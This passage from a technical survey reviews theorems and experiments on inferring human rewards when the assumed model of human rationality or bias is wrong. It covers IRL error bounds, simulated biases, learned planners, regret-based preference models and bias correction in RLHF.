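Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter and θ* is the true one. The left side averages over datasets the person might produce, and the right side over states the person visits. The theorem assumes that a single θ* fits the person's behaviour best and that both policies are strongly log-concave, meaning that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c.

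With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ̃ that gives the behaviour the highest average log-probability. Because of the curvature, moving from θ̃ to θ* lowers that average by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². The true policy gives a higher average than the assumed policy at θ* by exactly the KL divergence, and no θ gives a higher average than the true policy. The drop from θ̃ to θ* is therefore at most this divergence, which gives the bound.

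The inferred preference can have the wrong sign even when the bound holds. In the salad and cake example, let θ be the advantage of salad, limited to between −2 and 2. The curvature of the assumed model is then at least 0.105, and the KL divergence is 0.62, so the squared error is at most about 12. The actual squared error is 2.4², or about 5.8, which is within the bound, but the learner still infers a preference for cake.

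Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount factor:

KL ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 8 × 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.02) = 400. A model in which the person picks among the four actions at random is never more than ln 4, or about 1.39, from the truth. The bound is linear in the error, but here it is useful only if the two discount factors agree to within about 0.00002. It is more informative over short horizons. For discount factors of 0.50 and 0.49, it is about 0.31. The paper's similar bound for false beliefs about transitions is also uninformative over long horizons, because it divides by (1 − γ)².

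### Why the two sets of theorems are compatible

Strong log-concavity requires the fit to get worse in every direction away from the best θ, but potential shaping changes the reward without changing the fit. If θ can describe both R and R′ in the café example, c is 0 and the bound is infinite. The theorem of Hong and colleagues therefore applies only after a designer has reduced the reward to parameters that behaviour can identify. Theorems 4 and 5 allow any table of rewards, and potential shaping can change every such table without changing the fit.

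Hong and colleagues bound the average error for one true reward, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every reward. Their measures of error can also give very different results for the same mistake. If a person prefers salad by 0.01 and the learner infers the opposite, the squared error in θ is 0.0004 and the STARC distance is 1. If a person prefers cake by 1.39 and a learner with the wrong β infers 2.77, the squared error is 1.9 and the STARC distance is 0. STARC better indicates whether an assistant that optimises the learnt reward will pursue the right things, but it does not measure how much a mistake matters to the person.

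Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether to expect it in ordinary cases. This objection is weaker for single choices than for plans. When a person makes one Boltzmann choice and the rewards are linear in θ, the log-probabilities are concave in θ. When the person plans ahead, an action's value is that of the best plan starting with it, and the best plan can change with θ. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is optimal for θ between 0 and 4 and between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They take their experiments as evidence that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but warn that relying on the bound when the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without the user knowing.

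Skalse and Abate concede that limiting the possible rewards may weaken their negative results. In the café example, if every reward had to lie between −1 and 1, Φ at the café could be at most 2, and the wrong discount factor would add at most 0.02. The effect can be larger in longer environments. The limits also have to be true of the person, and some common ones do not help. For example, Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action still allows shaping, with Φ(s′) replaced by its average.

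### People who are suboptimal or still learning

In 2026, researchers sought guarantees under weaker assumptions about the person. The main results of Villin and colleagues require an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of known weight, with a reward that is linear in known features. An extension covers an expert who acts as if maximising a slightly different reward, provided that reward is the same in every environment. No number of demonstrations removes the extra error that comes from the expert's regret. If only the assumed noise level is wrong, this extra error grows at most with the square of the relative error in that level, so the bound is much lower for a 10% error than for a 50% error.

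A small, constant temptation fits this assumption, since the person acts as if cake were worth slightly more. The assistant may then do about as badly as the person, whereas Christiano's goal is to leave out the person's mistakes. A person who plans with a different discount factor generally does not fit the assumption, because explaining their behaviour would take a different reward in each environment.

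Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still learning what they like. One model assumes only "no regret", meaning that the person's average loss per step falls to zero over time. For a single repeated choice, a reward learner can then predict that the person's latest action is the best one, and its total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1. But it cannot learn the values of the other actions, because a person who has settled on the best film genre need not reveal how the others compare. The other model assumes that the person's estimates converge to the true rewards but that their choices stay noisy, with a known β. Because of this noise, the reward learner can infer each action's value from how often the person chooses it, and the average error in the inferred values falls to zero. Neither model covers a temptation that never fades, like that of the salad and cake chooser, who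 loses 0.8 per meal on average however many meals go by.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces a rule for how people choose with a declared limit, for each of several demonstrators, on how much value that person loses by not acting optimally. The learner keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. For the salad and cake chooser, with rewards between 0 and 1, a correct limit is 0.8. That limit rules out no rewards, since even a person who preferred cake would lose no more than 0.2 by choosing this way. Adding a second person who takes salad 95% of the time, with a limit of 0.05, rules out every reward under which cake is better by more than about 0.05.

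Kim and colleagues prove that this method can come arbitrarily close to the rewards that make the optimal policy optimal, even in cases where maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a constant error. The guarantee depends on the declared limits being true. If someone declared a limit of 0.1 for the chooser who takes cake 80% of the time, the learner would discard every reward under which salad is better by more than 0.125, including the true one. The limits are also normative assumptions, because behaviour alone does not show how much value a person is losing.

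## Experiments with simulated biases and with real people

Most of the theorems describe worst cases, so they do not show how large the errors are for biases that people actually have. Measuring these errors in real people is hard, because a researcher must know a person's true reward to check the inferred one and cannot choose which biases the person has. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people whose rewards and biases they set themselves.

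### Simulated people with one known bias

A rational planner can work out the value of each state by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max Σ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The maximum runs over actions and the sum over next states. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this formula. For example:

- Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann-weighted average produces noisy choices.
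- Raising the transition probabilities to a high power, and rescaling them, produces an illusion of control, in which the person treats the likeliest outcome as almost certain.
- Giving extra probability to outcomes with high values produces optimism.
- Compressing large rewards and multiplying losses by a constant produces loss aversion.
- Lowering γ, or stopping after a few updates, produces myopia.

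They ran these planners in 20 random environments, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps and calculated the exact probability of each reward function. Its score was the log loss, −ln(probability given to the true reward), so lower was better. If all 64 are equally likely at the start, a learner that makes no inference scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

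When the learner knew the exact bias, it often did better with a biased person than with a rational one. With 30 steps, this happened for at least one setting of every bias except loss aversion. The reason is that a rational person may act the same way under many different rewards. In a small grid with a hole in it, the rational person always detoured around the hole to a large reward, whether a smaller reward nearby was worth 0 or 1. The myopic person went to the smaller reward whenever it was worth anything, which revealed its value.

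A driving simulation with four possible rewards gave the same result. A learner that gives all four equal probability scores ln 4, or about 1.386. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the learner scored 1.383, so it had learned almost nothing. After watching one who planned three steps ahead, it scored 0.690, about as good as ruling out two of the four rewards.

This advantage disappeared when the learner used the wrong model. If it assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, it could score worse than if it had made no inference. For example, when a myopic person walks to a small reward nearby, the Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as a larger one further away.

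Log loss heavily penalises misplaced confidence. A learner that gives the true reward a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9, whether the rewards it favours would lead to harmless or terrible behaviour. The result therefore shows that learners became confident in false rewards, but not how much damage an assistant would do by acting on them.

The learner's model of the bias did not have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that represented myopia as a low discount factor when the simulated person actually stopped planning after a few steps. But each simulated person had a single bias of a type the learner knew, whereas real people have several, including some that nobody has described.

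### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid specifying the bias in advance by training a neural network to plan as the person does. To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. In one version of their method, they also assumed that they knew the person's reward in some tasks. In the other, they instead assumed that the person is close to optimal, so they first trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

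They tested both versions on 12 simulated people in 14-by-14 grids. One person was optimal, five had biases such as myopia or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a robot earned when it planned for the inferred reward function.

| How the learner modelled the person | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
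|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on the person, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network trained on the person, no rewards known | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner for a near-optimal person | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner scored 7 to 10 points higher than assuming Boltzmann rationality. However, the network only approximates good planning, which lowered its score. For the optimal person, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the network that had learned from known rewards earned 86.9%.

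Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the gain from learning the bias. Their results support this for the six people without noise. The exact planner did better than both learned planners for all six, even though its model was wrong for the five with biases. The conclusion does not hold for noisy people, because the exact planner earned only 8.7% for two of them.

Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the robot earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version predicted the optimal person's actions in new grids 72.4% of the time, more often than any other version, while the exact planner predicted only 25.7% of them. This version's planner and reward together reproduced the behaviour well, but the reward was almost useless, which is an example in practice of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

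A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) found in simulations that some of these mistakes cancel out on average. The results were worst when the learner wrongly included the best option in the person's choice set and also left out some of the real options. In that case, the mean regret was 2.06, the maximum was 24.7, and the learner could infer the opposite of the true reward.

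### Demonstrations from people

Researchers can know a real person's reward if they assign it, for example by paying for points in a game. They can then check the inferred reward against the assigned one, but such experiments leave out temptations and other conflicts among the person's own wants.

Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people in 2016. Participants walked through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration, and that they would also earn money for the learner's points.

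Milli and Dragan compared a "literal" robot, which assumes that people are just trying to score points, with a "pedagogic" robot, which assumes that they are trying to teach. They had proved that taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating someone who is not teaching as a teacher. The proof compares both cases with a literal robot watching someone who is not teaching. That robot does at least as well if the person teaches instead, because a teacher is defined as someone whose behaviour is at least as useful to a literal robot. A pedagogic robot watching the same non-teacher would do no better than the literal one, which already has the right model of the person.

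The data matched this ranking. The pedagogic robot with people who were simply acting did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when both were paired with people who were teaching, though this difference was not significant. This is partly because only 70% of those people fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. But in simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's, so the people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

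The teaching model was nonetheless better at predicting what these people did. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how a model can predict behaviour better but infer goals worse. In nine observations, people with goal A take action 1 twice and action 2 once, and people with goal B take action 2 twice and action 3 four times. Two models give these probabilities:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
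|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal B, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly and gives the nine actions four times as high a probability as the second. Actions 1 and 3 reveal the goal under either model, so only the three cases of action 2 matter for inference. A learner that starts with even odds on the two goals keeps those odds under the first model, so it gives the true goals in those cases a joint probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8. Under the second model its odds are two to one for goal B, so the joint probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or about 0.15.

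The second model scores higher only because the learner starts with the wrong odds. Goal B accounts for six of the nine observations, so the correct odds are two to one for B. With those odds, the first model would score 4/27, or about 0.15, and the second 16/125, or about 0.13. The error in the human model helps in this example because it offsets the error in the starting odds.

Hong and colleagues tested whether a more accurate human model leads to a more accurate inferred reward. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft to a landing pad, and a neural network learned to imitate them. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The reward learner had to infer the pad's position using a human model that mixed near-optimal play with the network's imitation of the players. As the share of imitation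 rose, the error in the inferred position fell. Results were similar for simulated people with myopia, false beliefs about the controls, or too little practice.

This supports the theorem that the average reward error shrinks with the model's error, but the test was favourable. The mixture moved directly towards the players' behaviour until it matched exactly, whereas a designer who corrects one bias in a model may make another worse. The reward was also a single number that could be identified from behaviour, so the potential shaping behind Skalse and Abate's worst results could not arise.

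### Combining different kinds of feedback

A wrong β is harmless in IRL if it only changes the scale of the reward, but it can matter when a learner combines several kinds of feedback. Suppose a learner is trying to infer whether the reward for salad is 1 higher or 1 lower than the reward for cake. A single choice of cake favours the second possibility by exp(β) to 1. If the learner assumes β = 10 for demonstrations and β = 1 for comparisons, one clumsy demonstration in favour of cake cancels ten comparisons in favour of salad.

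*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) examined how much the assumed rationality level, β, matters when data is scarce. The learner first estimated β from feedback on tasks with known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five new responses. With noisy simulated people, it had much lower regret than a learner that assumed β = 1.

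Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. The probability that the model gives to a person's mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Too low a β only makes the learner more cautious. Chan and colleagues' poor results for the Boltzmann model may therefore be partly due to their high β of 10.

Estimating β also helped with some biases that the Boltzmann model does not include. It reduced regret for myopic people but not for optimistic ones. When the optimism was strong, no reward function made the Boltzmann model behave much like the person. Even for myopia, a learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better than one that only estimated β.

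The value of β also affects which question a learner should ask. Ghosal and colleagues had their learner choose the question with the highest expected information gain. Demonstrations were the most informative for people with a high β, because the person picks from a huge number of paths. Comparisons were better for people with a low β, because a noisy person with many options often picks one that reveals little. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed 1 for both often asked the wrong kind of question, which reduced its performance more than misinterpreting the answers did.

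Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations and helped most when the learner could choose its questions. It made little difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to show how much β varies in general. The method also requires people to be as reliable about an assigned reward as they are about their own wants.

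### What people judge when they compare two clips

Researchers who train robots or game-playing agents often ask people to compare two short segments of behaviour. The usual model applies the Boltzmann rule to each segment's partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting,

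regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

where V* is the total reward that an optimal agent would collect from that state on.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. One segment goes two steps towards the goal, and another goes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first segment has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model with β = 1 therefore predicts that people will choose the first segment 98% of the time.

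Knox and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare segments from a delivery game. The game's rewards were known, and included 50 points for reaching the destination and a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model predicted people's choices better, and the rewards inferred with it led to better policies.

The partial-return model also has a problem that more data cannot fix. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But in the example, the reward for each step would then be 1 instead of −1, and the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues found that, without a correction for this, the partial-return model performed catastrophically in games that end at a goal.

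A 2023 follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examines the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The learner then treats the "optimal advantage" of each action, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), as its reward. This is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*, averaged over next states, so recovering it exactly leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The mistake can therefore be harmless in the original environment, but it may matter if the transition function or the discount factor changes.

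The choice between the two models matters less for chatbots. The models make identical predictions when both segments start from the same state, run to the end of the task and have outcomes that don't depend on chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if each answer counts as a single action. The models can differ when people compare unfinished parts of a longer task.

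Another option is to change how people answer so that their comparisons are closer to the assumed model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes three ways to do this, though changing the wording of the question had significant effects only in some settings.

### Biased labels in the training of language models

Some sets of comparisons fit no reward function even if every rater is unbiased. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that pooling the judgments of people who disagree can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

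Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, study bias rather than disagreement. They give each comparison its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

Here D is another language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, t is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes t. A comparison that looks biased gets a β near 0 and has little effect on the reward.

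Their larger test used CogBias, a dataset of about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases, such as anchoring. They simulated biased raters by labelling the biased answer as better three times as often as the correct one, and trained a language model on the resulting rewards. The model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. With β fixed at 1, it chose the correct answer only about 1.7% of the time. Other fixed values and random values of β did about as badly.

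A fixed β fails because it changes the strength of every label equally, so the learner still follows the majority. With three biased labels for each correct one, the learner prefers the correct answer only if the β for the correct label is more than three times the β for the biased ones. The method therefore depends on how well the judge tells correct labels from biased ones. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 points over the fixed-β model. For the four types on which it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point.

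On a smaller dataset with only 21 test questions, the model scored 49.2%, while the fixed-β models scored about 9 to 10%. The model's score was 8.3 points higher than before training, but this increase was not significant.

Horter and colleagues assigned the biased labels themselves, so their results do not measure how much bias real raters pass on to a deployed model. Their method also needed some correct answers to choose k and t. On CogBias, they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it tended to get them backwards. Such examples are much harder to find when raters are expressing what they want, because no answer key shows which preferences are mistakes.
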